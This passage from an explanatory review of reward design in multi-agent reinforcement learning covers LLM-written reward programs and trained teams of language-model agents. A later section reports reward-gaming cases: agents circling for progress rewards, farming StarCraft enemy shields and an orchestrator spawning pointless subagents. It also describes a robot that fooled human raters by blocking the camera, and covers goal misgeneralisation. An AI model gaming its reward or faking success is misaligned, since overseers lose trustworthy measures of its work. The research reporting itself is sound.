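The versions also differed in the reward for winning, which rose from 1 to 200. This increase probably made little difference to QMIX, because its best policy never won a test battle in the goal-only version. CMAE won almost half of its battles in two of the goal-only tasks, so the larger reward may account for some of its improvement.

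The zero scores also depend on the learning method and how long it trains. Two other exploration methods scored zero on the goal-only box task after 3 million steps but reached 80% success with more training, one after 160 million steps and the other after 307 million. In the hardest battle, the stalkers must scatter the zealots and fight them one at a time. Liu and colleagues found it extremely difficult for any method to learn this without intermediate rewards. In 2025, the contrastive learner won 95% of battles in the SMAX version with a goal-only reward, although SMAX is only an imitation of the original game.

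Later comparisons added potential-based rewards. In *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents receive the original reward only when all of them have finished their tasks. Potential-based shaping also rewards each agent when it finishes its own. The paper calls this shaping crucial to learning optimal policies, based on tests without it.

*Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) studies a task in which agents must get past lasers to reach an exit but originally get no reward for crossing one. When the researchers added a potential-based reward for each crossing, every learner they tested solved the task. In other versions, this reward arrives a set number of steps after the crossing. Agents still receive any outstanding rewards when time runs out, so changing the delay doesn't change the number of rewards. This makes it possible to study credit assignment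 over time separately from reward frequency, though most changes to a reward alter both.

### Rewards written by a language model

In all these experiments, people chose the incremental rewards. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) instead had a language model write them as short programs. They used Overcooked, a game in which two simulated cooks prepare and deliver soups. The game gives a reward of 20 for each soup delivered and nothing for earlier steps. This is already an incremental reward, since a team that delivers six soups receives it six times, although Urgun and Gungor call it sparse.

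The search starts with a description of the task and of the information the game makes available. From these, the language model writes four reward programs. The system rejects any that don't run properly and limits the size of the rewards. It then trains a new team with MAPPO under each program, giving agent i

r̃ᵢ = r_task + λ · rᵢ

where r_task is the reward for soups, rᵢ is the program's addition and λ sets its weight. After 21 training iterations, the system scores each team by its soup rewards alone. The language model receives the scores and writes four more programs.

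It also receives three measures: how unequally the program rewarded the two cooks, whether it tended to reward them at the same moments, and how closely their actions depended on each other. None of these affects which program the search selects, so a program that rewards cooks for hoarding onions can't be selected unless its team also delivers more soups than the other programs' teams.

| Kitchen | Soup reward alone | Best program, first round | Best program, second round |
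|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 148 | 180 | 188 |
| Forced Coordination | 32 | 55 | 103 |
| Coordination Ring | 13 | 102 | 153 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 231 | 322 | 381 |

The entries are average soup rewards per episode. The gains relative to the starting score were largest in two kitchens where the cooks easily get in each other's way or have to hand things over. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can reach everything, so one has to pass ingredients to the other before either earns anything.

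The paper gives 0.15 deliveries per episode for Coordination Ring with the soup reward alone, but that would earn 3 rather than the reported 13. The figure is probably a misprint for 0.65, which would earn 13 and match the paper's claim of a nearly 12-fold increase to 7.65 deliveries.

The search result was the best of eight runs, while the soup reward alone apparently had one run. Even if all the programs were useless and scores varied only by luck, the best of eight runs would, on average, score about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. The paper's error ranges show variation between test episodes, not between training runs, so they can't be used to estimate this effect. Luck could explain a good part of the gain in Cramped Room. It is much less likely to explain the rise from 13 to 153, though repeated training runs would be a direct test.

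The second round may also have done better because it added four more attempts. A search that wrote eight programs without feedback would show whether the scores and measures helped the language model.

The results also don't show that a language model writes better rewards than a person, since Urgun and Gungor compared its programs only with the soup reward. Hand-written rewards also help in Overcooked. *CooT* (2025) removed the intermediate rewards from two existing methods that train agents with a varied population of partners, and both did substantially worse in most kitchens. Much of the gain from the language model's programs might therefore come from having any sensible reward for the steps before delivery.

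The programs can also change which policy is best. Scoring by soups guards against this only when another candidate does better, so it can't remove a fault all eight share. In *LLM-ALSO* (2026), the language model instead adjusts the settings of a potential-based reward for level-based foraging. The researchers keep the learner the same within each comparison and test every team on the original reward. Poor settings can still slow learning.

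### Settings chosen for another reward

Keeping a learner's settings fixed makes the reward the only difference, but it can also favour the reward those settings were chosen for. Osman and colleagues took IPPO's settings for Connector and SMAX from published work and do not report tuning them separately for each reward.

On Connector, the rewards differ greatly in scale. If starts and targets are spread evenly over the 10×10 grid, the average distance between them is 6.6 squares. Ten agents that never move would then lose 66 per step under the distance reward, for a return of about −4,200 with γ = 0.99. Under On Connection, the return cannot exceed 10. A learning rate that suits a value network predicting numbers up to 10 may be far too high or too low for one predicting thousands. If a team did badly under the distance reward, the cause could therefore be the settings, and dividing the reward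 by 100 might fix the problem without changing which policies are best.

Contrastive PPO avoids this problem because it never predicts the size of a return. That is a practical advantage of describing a goal, but it also means that part of the wide spread in results among rewards might disappear with settings suited to each reward.

Tuning the settings separately for each reward also has a drawback, as in Atrazhev's foraging experiment, because the teams can then differ in their settings as well as their reward. Keeping the settings fixed shows what happens when a designer changes only the reward in a working program. Tuning each reward with a search of equal size shows how well each can do with suitable settings. An experimenter who reported both results could tell how much of the gap between the teams came from the settings.

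Tuning is unlikely to explain every failure. QMIX ran with the default settings of its published code, which its developers probably chose with damage rewards in mind. But no learning rate can help a team whose rewards are all zero. Settings that make the agents explore more might lead to a first win. Liu and colleagues gave QMIX a bonus for visiting new states and tried three sizes of bonus and two schedules for reducing random actions. Its win rate with three marines a side rose from 0% to 11.7%. With damage rewards and no bonus, it was 97.9%.

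## Trials with teams of language models

In the Overcooked experiment, a language model wrote rewards for other agents. In 2026 several groups trained teams whose members are language models. These agents can follow instructions and write messages before they train as a team, so they may reach a goal by chance far more often than an untrained team in a grid world. But each agent produces thousands of pieces of text per episode, which makes credit harder to assign.

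### One reward for four copies of a model

In *s³*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) trained teams of four copies of one small language model. The copies have no leader or assigned roles. They work at the same time, each with its own private history, and can message one teammate or all of them at any time. Each copy can generate about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in total for reasoning, tool use and messages.

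The study has two tasks. In the pooling task, each agent receives one private number from 1 to 99, and the team succeeds if any agent submits all the numbers in ascending order. In the search task, each agent explores its own copy of the same maze, a branching tree of 391 rooms with an exit at one of 27 dead ends. The team succeeds as soon as one agent reaches the exit.

Every agent receives the same reward at the end:

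R = S × (1 − 0.25 × share of the team's token allowance used)

S is 1 if the team succeeded and 0 if it failed. A team that succeeds with half its allowance earns 0.875, and one that uses all of it earns 0.75. This is a goal-only reward with a penalty for using the allowance, and any success earns more than any failure.

The token penalty applies only to successes because penalizing failures would reward a failing team for giving up early. Suppose eight teams all failed at the same problem and the penalty applied to them. A team that used a tenth of its tokens would get −0.025, while one that used them all would get −0.25. Training would then reinforce whatever made the team with the smaller penalty stop early, at a stage when the agents most need to keep trying.

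The token penalty can still affect which policy is best. A team that always succeeds but uses its whole token allowance earns an average reward of 0.75. A team that succeeds 80% of the time using a fifth of its allowance earns slightly more, 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. Jha and colleagues did not report a run without the penalty, so its effect on success is unknown.

S depends on the team's best answer, not on how many agents were right. If the reward were the sum of the agents' successes, a team of sixteen could receive four times as much as a team of four for solving the same problem. An average would remove that advantage, but Jha and colleagues say it would encourage each agent to solve the problem separately and then argue for a consensus. Scoring only the best answer lets three agents spend the whole episode helping a fourth without lowering S.

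### Comparing whole teams

The method makes no attempt to work out which agent deserves credit. It runs eight separate teams on the same problem and gives each team an advantage,

A = (R − average reward of the eight teams) / standard deviation of the eight rewards

Every token a team member writes receives this same advantage. If two teams succeed with half their tokens and six fail, each successful team gets +1.73 and each failed team gets −0.58. An idle agent in a successful team also gets +1.73. As with other shared rewards, such errors in assigning credit cancel only over many episodes.

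If all eight teams fail at a problem, every advantage is zero and the teams learn nothing from it. In the first 20 updates of the pooling task, about 3% of teams succeeded. At that rate, 22% of groups of eight contain at least one success, so about seven of the 32 problems in each update provided a learning signal.

### When more agents help

Adding agents makes pooling harder and search easier, and Jha and colleagues give a formula for each. In pooling, let q be the chance that one agent's number reaches another agent, which requires the first to send it and the second to read it and record it correctly. If these transfers are independent, an agent in a team of N gets all the other numbers with probability qᴺ⁻¹. Any of the N agents will do, so the team's chance of success is at most

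N × qᴺ⁻¹

With q = 0.5, this limit is 4 × 0.125 = 0.5 for four agents and 16 × 0.5¹⁵, or about 0.0005, for sixteen. Transfers have to become much more reliable as the team grows. In a team of sixteen, a given agent gets all 15 missing numbers 21% of the time if q is 0.9, and 86% of the time if q is 0.99. In practice the transfers aren't independent, because an agent that never sends its number leaves all its teammates without it.

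In search, suppose each agent working alone finds the exit with probability p. The chance that at least one of N agents finds it is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each agent independently has a 0.2 probability of solving a task, the probability that at least one succeeds is 0.59 for four agents and 0.97 for sixteen. A team that communicates has to beat the figure for its size to show that communication helped.

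### Silence under individual reward

To separate the effect of the shared reward from that of communication, Jha and colleagues trained other teams whose agents could send messages but were each rewarded only for their own success. They also trained agents alone and tested four of them side by side. The table gives success rates for four agents on 32 new problems, averaged over six attempts per problem.

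| Training | Pooling, before → after | Search, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 1.6% → 93.2% | 84.9% → 89.6% |
| Individual reward | 1.6% → 12.5% | 84.9% → 90.6% |
| Imitation of successful teams | 1.6% → 34.9% | Not run |
| Shared reward, no messages | Not run | 69.8% → 70.3% |
| Agents trained alone | Not run | 81.8% → 80.2% |
| Shared reward, no demonstrations | No pooling team had any | 2.6% → 13.5% |
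| Agents trained alone, no demonstrations | Not run | 12.0% → 15.1% |

In pooling, sending a number uses a few of an agent's tokens and can help only its teammates. Under the individual reward, more and more agents waited to read the others' numbers before sending their own, and many never sent theirs. Late in training, agents that never sent a message gave the right answer 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for agents that sent something, but teams with a silent agent succeeded less often. By then, about three-quarters of failed teams had a silent member.

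The 5.6% doesn't prove that silence helped. Agents that received a message while still writing their first thoughts were much more likely never to send one (54% against 16%), and they had a better chance of completing the list because they already had a teammate's number. The way advantages were calculated may also have discouraged messages. Under the individual reward, each agent was compared with all the others that attempted the same problem, including its teammates. If one of the 32 agents succeeds, it gets an advantage of about +5.6 and each of the others gets −0.18, including the teammate whose message made the success possible. That teammate would have got 0 if it had stayed silent and all 32 had failed.

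The agents did not appear to reason their way into withholding information. Silent agents mentioned rewards or credit in about 1% of their turns and planned to send their number in almost half. The change in behaviour came from training rather than from the description of the incentive, since both conditions used the same prompts and even the individually rewarded agents read that the team shared one reward.

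Under the shared reward, the agents moved towards a routine in which each broadcast its number exactly once. Early in training, teams that did this succeeded about 30 percentage points more often than teams that exchanged direct messages. By the end, about 80% of teams used the routine, and fewer than one agent in 200 read its messages before sending its own number. Most of the remaining failures came from agents that had all four numbers but copied one wrongly. The agents received no reward for sending messages, so a goal-only reward was enough to teach them to share their numbers.

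The routine partly carried over to larger teams, although training had used only four agents. Shared-reward teams outperformed individual-reward teams by 55 percentage points with eight agents and by 18 points with twelve. With sixteen agents, every method performed poorly.

### Search needed demonstrations

Results in search did not differ significantly between the two rewards. An agent that learns from a teammate that a branch is empty is more likely to reach the exit itself, so messages are useful even to agents rewarded individually. Similarly, in the pursuit experiments, the shared reward mattered most when an agent could not succeed alone.

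However, this is a weaker test of the individual reward than the pooling task. Both groups began with a policy that already communicated, because Jha and colleagues had first trained it on demonstrations in which four scripted explorers searched smaller mazes, announced which branch they were taking and reported the branches they had exhausted. Reinforcement learning then raised the success rate by only about five percentage points under either reward. The experiment shows that the policy still shared information after 200 updates with the individual reward, but it does not show that this reward could have taught it to share.

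Without the demonstrations, the shared reward raised success in search from 2.6% to only 13.5%, slightly below the 15.1% of four agents trained alone. The binary reward was therefore not enough for these agents to learn to search well in 200 updates. The rarity of success cannot explain the whole difference from pooling, which started at a lower success rate and reached 93%. In pooling, the prompt specified what the agents should share and included an example message, so a team only had to carry out a few steps reliably. In search, the shortest route to the exit took 30 moves, and searching the whole maze could take 780.

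The agents without demonstrations also explored very little, taking the first door on the list in 99.9% of first moves. They solved 28% of mazes whose exit was behind that door and 0.3% of those whose exit was behind the third. When the exit was behind the third door, all eight teams in nearly every group would have failed, producing no update. An incremental reward for each new branch searched might have helped, but Jha and colleagues did not try one. Demonstrations instead made early successes common, as an easier starting task did for Grupen's pursuers.

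The comparison with agents that could not send messages overstates the benefit of communication. The communicating team led by 19 percentage points, but the silent agents had started from demonstrations in which they could rely on messages. Without messages, they tended to search the same branches and did worse than agents trained alone. Against four agents trained alone, the communicating team led by nine points, but this lead was not significant after correction for multiple tests. With six agents, the lead was seven points and remained significant after the correction. With eight or more, separate searches succeeded so often that communication could add little.

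Each result comes from a single training run, and the six attempts per problem don't measure how much results would vary between runs. The 81-point gap between shared and individual rewards in pooling is unlikely to be due to variation between training runs, but the smaller differences in search could be.

### Payments that fade to zero

The company Moonshot trained its large language model, Kimi K2.5, with incremental rewards for teamwork. According to its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), one copy of the model acts as an orchestrator, which can divide a task into parts, create subagents to work on them in parallel and combine their results. Only the orchestrator learns. The subagents are fixed earlier versions of the model, and the orchestrator treats their answers as information from its environment. This avoids having to decide whether the orchestrator or a subagent caused a failure,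 but the subagents do not improve at teamwork.

The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

r_parallel rewards creating subagents, and r_finish depends on the share of assigned subtasks that the subagents complete. The last part, r_perf, depends on how well the task was done. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ fall to zero during training.

The reward for creating subagents addresses serial collapse, the report's term for an orchestrator doing everything itself. An orchestrator that has not yet learned to divide work may succeed more often alone. If it then stops delegating, it never gets the practice that would make delegation worthwhile. Hunters that learn to wait because their partners are clumsy have a similar problem.

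But an orchestrator can exploit this reward by creating subagents with nothing useful to do. The report calls this spurious parallelism and presents the reward for finished subtasks as the remedy. The orchestrator can exploit that reward too, by assigning subtasks too trivial to fail. The report does not describe this, but the formula allows it.

In a hypothetical example of how the rewards interact, both weights are 0.3, r_parallel is the number of subagents divided by ten, and r_finish is the share of subtasks completed.

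| Strategy | Chance of a correct answer (reward for outcome alone) | With payment for subagents | With both payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work alone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Four useful subtasks, all finished | 0.60 | 0.72 | 1.02 |
| Ten pointless subtasks, none finished | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Ten trivial subtasks, all finished | 0.45 | 0.75 | 1.05 |

With only the reward for subagents, pointless subtasks score higher than useful ones. Adding the second reward corrects this, but trivial subtasks then score highest. If both weights fall together, useful subtasks score highest once the weights are below 0.25. At zero, the ranking depends only on the outcome.

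Gradually reducing an added reward in this way is called annealing. Unlike potential-based shaping, an annealed reward can favour the wrong policy for much of the run and restores the original task only at the end. But while the added reward lasts, it pushes the agent towards the rewarded behaviour, even if the agent has never succeeded at the task.

The timing matters because annealing changes the reward without erasing what the agent has learned. If the extra rewards last too long, the orchestrator may keep creating trivial subtasks and rarely try anything better. If they end too soon, serial collapse can return. For instance, if the orchestrator in the example still delegates poorly, so that its four useful subtasks lead to a correct answer only 45% of the time, it gets more reward by working alone once the weights fall below about 0.04.

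Moonshot also limited the time an episode could take. It counted critical steps, which add the orchestrator's own steps at each stage to those of the slowest subagent:

critical steps = Σ (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest subagent)

If the orchestrator takes one step to divide 12 steps of work equally among three subagents, the stage counts as 1 + 4 = 5 steps. If one subagent gets ten steps of work and the others get one each, it counts as 1 + 10 = 11. Extra subagents save time under this measure only if they shorten the longest piece of work. The training tasks were also hard to complete one step at a time within the limit, which gave the orchestrator a reason to delegate even without a reward for delegating.

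### What Moonshot disclosed

In its announcement of the model, Kimi calls the method "staged reward shaping" and claims that the swarm cut running time by 80% in internal tests. The technical report gives a speed-up of up to 4.5 times on wide searches, which require collecting many pieces of information. On a benchmark of such searches, the score for individual items rose from 72.7% with a single agent to 79.0% with the swarm. Because these figures compare the swarm with a single agent, rather than with a swarm trained on the outcome alone, they don't measure what either extra reward contributed.

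Zhang (2026) surveys 84 works in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* and treats Kimi as the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. Zhang notes that Moonshot has not disclosed the schedule for lowering the weights, and has published too little about the training data, the optimiser and tests of the separate components for anyone to reproduce the result. Jha and colleagues' experiment is much smaller, but it has comparison groups, which Moonshot's figures lack.

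The survey differs from the developer's report mainly in how it describes r_parallel. Zhang describes it as a reward for genuine speed-up over working in sequence, while Moonshot's report calls it an "instantiation reward" that encourages the creation of subagents. Under Zhang's version, subagents that do nothing useful would receive no reward, so spurious parallelism would hardly be a problem. Moonshot's version explains why a second reward, r_finish, was needed. The two accounts also differ slightly on r_finish. Zhang describes it as a reward for subagents that reach termination, which would include those that give up, while Moonshot's report requires subagents to complete their subtasks. In both accounts, the two weights fall to zero.

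An outside test suggests that Kimi K2.5 still creates more parallel work than it can use well. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) had ten models direct subagents on eight kinds of task. Kimi K2.5 kept the most subagents running at once, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, with slightly fewer, saved at least as much time. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most with only a moderate number. Kimi may have kept a habit from being rewarded for subagents during training, but other features of its training or its response to the prompt could also explain the result. The benchmark cannot distinguish between these causes because it compares finished models that differ in far more than their reward.

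### Other payments for teamwork

Other work from 2026 uses either a single reward for the team or rewards for particular steps. *Avalon-M1* (2026) gives every agent the same advantage, as Jha and colleagues do. Its chief agent hires up to eight specialists and writes their roles. But according to Jha and colleagues, the reward sums over all the agents and penalises the chief for hiring fewer than the budget allows, so it partly rewards team size. They also note that a single agent allowed to think for as many tokens as the team achieves about three-fifths of the team's gain.

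*Dr. MAS* (2026) also starts from one outcome reward, but the agents can be different models with different jobs. Zhang reports that the usual group comparison made training unstable here, and that *Dr. MAS* addresses this by calculating advantages separately for each agent. Training with a shared reward may therefore be more stable for identical copies, as in the pooling task, than for a team of specialists.

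Step-by-step rewards can assign credit more precisely. In *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (2026), a separate language model acts as a coach and scores every action from 0 to 10. If an agent fails because a teammate didn't create a file it needed, the coach gives the low score to the teammate, whereas a shared outcome reward would penalise both. However, the agents learn from the coach's scores, which may be wrong.

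*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) rewards agents for sharing information, for asking useful questions and for the answers they give privately. It assigns the reward for a statement to the words of that statement, not to the whole message. A reward for sharing information would give a silent agent in the pooling task a reason to send its number, even if it were otherwise rewarded only for its own answer. Even with frequent rewards, the method still needed a few examples for the model to imitate, because the model may rarely ask a useful question early in training.

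The size of such incremental rewards matters as much as their purpose. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) adds three bonuses to a reward of 1 for a correct answer: one for correct formatting, one for varied and parallel use of tools, and one for efficiency. The formatting and tool-use bonuses can each reach 1. As the formula is written, a wrong answer can therefore score 2 before efficiency is counted, while a correct answer with neither bonus scores 1. The s³ reward prevents this by multiplying the whole reward by success.

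In a survey, Zhang observes that methods with many added rewards tend to report smaller improvements over their own baselines than methods with few. Zhang suggests that extra rewards may give agents more to exploit, but offers this only as a hypothesis because the methods use different tasks and baselines. A method with many added rewards may also have started from a stronger baseline, with less room to improve.

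## Reports of unintended behaviour

Zhang's hypothesis that extra rewards give agents more to exploit comes from comparing published results, but researchers have described individual cases of such exploitation since the 1990s. In most, a designer rewarded a step towards the goal, and the agent found a way to repeat the step without finishing the task.

### Rewards an agent can collect again

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. According to their description, quoted by Klassen, the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

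The exact reward matters less than the lack of a penalty for moving away from the goal. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each metre it gets closer to a goal 1,000 metres away. Riding straight there earns 1,000, plus any reward for arriving, and then the rewards stop. If the agent instead rides in a circle with a radius of 20 metres, each lap takes it about 40 metres closer and then 40 metres away, which earns about 40. After 25 laps it has earned about 1,000, and it can keep circling. Penalising each metre of retreat by 1 would reduce the total reward for a lap to zero, as a potential based on distance does.

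The details change when others retell the story. In the lecture slides *Shaping*, Parr (2024) describes the extra reward as one for balancing and explains the circles as a way to avoid a risky turn towards the goal. A penalty for moving away from the goal fixes the fault that Randløv and Alstrøm described, but it would not be enough for an agent rewarded for every second it stays upright, because that agent could still gain by never reaching the goal.

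Ng, Harada and Russell described a similar case in 1999, in which the designers of a robot footballer wanted it to score goals but also rewarded it for touching the ball. According to Parr, the robot "vibrated" against the ball, touching it continually, and never tried to score. Parr doesn't give the size of either reward, but a small reward per touch would be enough to cause this. For example, if a touch earns 0.1 and a goal earns 10, a robot that touches the ball twice a second earns as much in 50 seconds as it would from a goal.

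OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players earn points for hitting targets along the course, not directly for making progress around it. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over the same three targets repeatedly, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

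DeepMind (2020) describes the reward for hitting targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. But according to OpenAI, the game did not directly reward progress, so the target reward had no progress reward to distort. Potential-based shaping would have removed any benefit from circling, but the designer would still have had to add a reward for finishing. Rewarding only the first hit on each target might have worked better, because the targets lie along the route and an agent would have to follow it to hit them all.

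### Enemies kept alive for their shields

All three of these agents acted alone. The best-documented case in a team comes from the benchmark introduced in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), where the overall aim is to win as many battles as possible. The default reward gives points for damaging and killing enemy units, with a bonus for winning. The paper encourages researchers to use this reward for all battles to keep comparisons fair, so any fault in it can affect many experiments.

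Units of one species, the Protoss, have shields that absorb damage and slowly regenerate. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) gives a first-hand account of agents exploiting this. When they could have killed an enemy, they instead repeatedly let its shield recover and damaged it again.

*Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports what looks like the same behaviour in a battle between three stalkers and five zealots. Agents trained with the paper's method, MA-Trace, soon won almost every time. Later in training, their return rose quickly while their win rate fell and became unstable. The researchers conclude that the agents had "apparently" learned to keep enemies alive for the reward.

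Their hedge is reasonable because the return and win rate don't directly show what the units did. Adding up the damage in each battle would be a better check. Ordinary health doesn't regenerate, so any damage beyond the enemies' starting health and shields must have been dealt to shields that had regenerated. *AI Finds A Way* also reports that a patch removed the exploit and that the agents then broke the simulator itself. The MA-Trace experiments may have predated the patch or used an older version.

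A calculation shows when waiting for a shield is worthwhile. Suppose a team earns 1 per point of damage, 10 per kill and 200 for winning. One enemy remains, with 100 points of health and no shield left. Killing it now earns 100 + 10 + 200 = 310. If the team waits for a 50-point shield to regrow, it earns 360, but later. Ignoring the time the attack itself takes, waiting is better if

360γⁿ > 310

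where n is the number of steps the shield needs. With γ = 0.99, the shield has to recover within 14 steps. If all five enemies are still alive without shields, the team compares 750 now with 1,000 later, and 28 steps is fast enough. With γ = 0.999, it could wait 149 steps even for a single enemy. A higher discount factor preserves the value of a late win, but it also makes this kind of farming more profitable.

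Damage rewards are still useful in this type of battle. In tests by Liu and colleagues, QMIX won such battles only when it received them. MA-Trace also learned to win before it learned to farm shields, so saving the policy with the best win rate would have kept a good team. Choosing by highest return instead could have kept the team that farmed shields. Reducing the damage reward to zero once the team wins reliably, as Moonshot did with its rewards for parallel work, would also remove the reason to farm.

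Teams have exploited incremental rewards elsewhere too. Abboud and Gal's grid agents could earn waypoint rewards by moving back and forth, and they reached very few targets. Moonshot reported that its orchestrator could create subagents with nothing useful to do. (Lazy agents are a different problem, because their idleness can raise the team's real performance for a time.)

Some researchers suspect that teams are especially vulnerable to unintended behaviour. Fu and colleagues argue that adjusting rewards is likely to mislead agents into unexpected cooperative behaviour. Osman and colleagues argue that a frequent team reward also has to assign credit between agents, so small mistakes can lead to degenerate cooperation. Their experiment with seven rewards doesn't test this explanation, because a low win rate can result from reward gaming or from too little signal.

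### Making the result outweigh the steps

A designer can keep small rewards for progress but make the final result count for far more. Andre and Teller (1999) did this for a team of 11 simulated footballers in *Evolving Team Darwin United*. They used genetic programming, which generates many teams of small programs and repeatedly recombines the better ones.

Andre and Teller intended each item on their scoring list to outweigh all the items below it combined. Getting near the ball earned thousandths of a point, and kicking it earned hundredths. Higher items included time spent with the ball in the opponents' half, then basic movement, then goals. Each goal was worth 1 point, while a win was worth 20 points more than a draw and 30 more than a loss.

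If the players' scores are added together, perfect kicking by all 11 is worth at most 0.11 points. A team would therefore lower its chance of turning a draw into a win by at most 0.11/20, or about half a percentage point, to get a perfect kicking score. The kicking score is also capped, so a player could not keep raising it by vibrating against the ball.

Evolution can use such tiny rewards because it only compares teams. If two teams both lose without scoring, a difference of 0.001 can decide which one survives. A neural network that estimates returns may miss that difference when other returns vary by 20 or 30, so the same reward weights might give a reinforcement learner little help at the start. Andre and Teller did not report a comparison without the ranking, so their result does not show that the ranking prevented reward gaming.

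At the 1998 RoboCup competition, the team won one match, lost one and drew one. It used an offside trap to draw with a much stronger team. The trap had evolved during practice against the previous year's champions. Nobody had designed it, but it helped the team do what its designers wanted. A designer therefore has to check whether unexpected behaviour harms the intended task before calling it reward gaming.

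### Passing the goal test without doing the task

A goal-only reward removes the incentive to repeat intermediate steps, but the designer still needs a test for whether the agent has reached the goal. DeepMind points out that the final outcome can be hard to describe accurately. Its example is a robot that had to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red brick's underside, so the robot raised the underside by turning the brick upside down instead of stacking it.

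OpenAI had suggested that a small amount of human feedback might have stopped its boat from circling, but people can also misjudge success. In a 2017 OpenAI experiment, a robot trained with human feedback to grasp objects learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

Goal tests for teams can have similar gaps. In a gathering task, the program might count the job as done when no items remain on the grid. If agents can push items over the edge, they can pass this test without collecting anything. Nimonkar and colleagues defined victory in battle as zero total enemy health, so a team that wins but loses most of its soldiers still earns the full reward, even if a designer also wants them to survive.

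Adding a penalty for failure can create another loophole. The StarCraft benchmark's sparse option gives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Suppose a battle that runs out of time earns 0, and the team can always avoid the enemy until then. If the team has a 40% chance of winning a fight, fighting earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, so running away is better. Without discounting, the team should fight only if it would win more than half the time. With a reward of 1 for winning and 0 otherwise, fighting is better than running away whenever the team has any chance of winning.

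A loophole in the goal test can be harder to find by chance than one in an incremental reward. The boat agent received a reward for every target it hit, so it could improve its circling gradually, whereas a team that has to push all five items off the grid gets no reward for the first four. But a loophole in the goal test can also be harder for the designer to notice. The MA-Trace team's win rate fell when it farmed shields, but a team that pushes every item off the grid would have a perfect success rate if the designer measured success with the same goal test. Potential-based shaping doesn't help because it also preserves policies that exploit the goal test.

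### The right reward and the wrong aim

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. In a new situation, the agent remains competent but pursues something that only happened to coincide with the reward during training.

In one experiment, an agent moved through mazes containing keys and chests. It earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. During training there were more chests than keys, so another key nearly always let the agent open another chest. When researchers tested it in mazes with more keys than chests, it kept collecting keys it could not use.

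In a maze with four keys and eight chests, an agent can use every key to open a chest. In a maze with eight keys and four chests, half the keys are useless. An agent that has learned to collect keys and one that has learned to open chests can behave almost identically in the first maze, so the reward during training gives little indication of which aim the agent has learned.

Nobody had rewarded the agent for collecting keys. It learned to value them because they led to rewards later, which is how reinforcement learning is supposed to handle delayed rewards. Removing incremental rewards would therefore not prevent this failure. Correcting the reward would not prevent it either, because the reward already matched the task. Training in mazes with spare keys would help, since an agent that kept collecting them would waste time.

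A team with a goal-only reward could make the same kind of mistake. If two robots learn to clear a warehouse where the heavy box always stands by the door, they could learn to meet at the door instead of at the box. If someone later moves the box, both robots may go to the door and wait for each other. Tests under new conditions can reveal such a mistake. Tsutsui et al. ran a test of this kind by letting people control the prey after the predators had trained against a computer.

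### A formal definition of reward gaming

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, gave a formal definition. They compare the reward as written, called the proxy, with a true reward that represents what the designer wants. The proxy can be gamed if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

J is a policy's expected return under the specified reward. Changing from π to π′ therefore raises the proxy return but lowers the true return.

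The safe gathering policy, which always collects four of the five items, and the risky one, which sometimes collects all five, fit this definition. If the true aim is to collect all five, the incremental reward is a proxy that agents can game by switching from the risky policy to the safe one. If the true aim is to deliver as many food parcels as possible, agents can game the goal-only reward by switching from the safe policy to the risky one.

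Skalse and colleagues proved that avoiding this problem completely is very difficult. If an agent can use any policy, including random ones, a proxy that cannot be gamed must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or be trivial, giving every policy the same return. (A true reward that gives every policy the same return also cannot conflict with any proxy.)

This condition is so strict because policies can be mixed at random. For example, three policies that always collect zero, four and five items have incremental returns of 0, 4 and 5, and goal-only returns of 0, 0 and 1. No change between these three policies raises one return and lowers the other. A fourth policy, which flips a coin at the start and collects either all five items or none, averages 2.5 under the incremental reward and 0.5 under the goal-only reward. Changing from this policy to the one that always collects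 four items raises the incremental return to 4 but lowers the goal-only return to 0.

In this example, the best policy under either reward is to collect all five items, so perfect learning would cause no harm. The definition shows only that a harmful change is possible, not that a learning algorithm will make it. It is most useful as a warning about teams that stop learning before they reach the best policy, as most do in practice.

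### Better learners and faulty rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built four environments with faulty rewards, covering traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and a video game. They compared agents whose abilities varied with factors such as network size and training time. More capable agents often earned more of the faulty reward but did worse at the intended task than less capable ones. In some cases, behaviour changed abruptly once an agent passed a certain level of ability.

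In one traffic example, an agent controlled a car that had to join a motorway. The designer wanted short journeys, but the reward was the average speed of all the cars. Agents with smaller networks merged, but those with larger networks learned to stop on the slip road, because merging slowed the many cars already on the motorway. For instance, if ten cars travel at 20 metres per second after the merge, their average speed is 20. If the agent's car stays still and the other nine travel at 25, the average is 22.5.

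A faulty reward can look harmless in tests with weak agents. This also affects comparisons between rewards. A small network might do well with an incremental reward because it cannot find the reward's loophole, while a larger network finds it and does worse.

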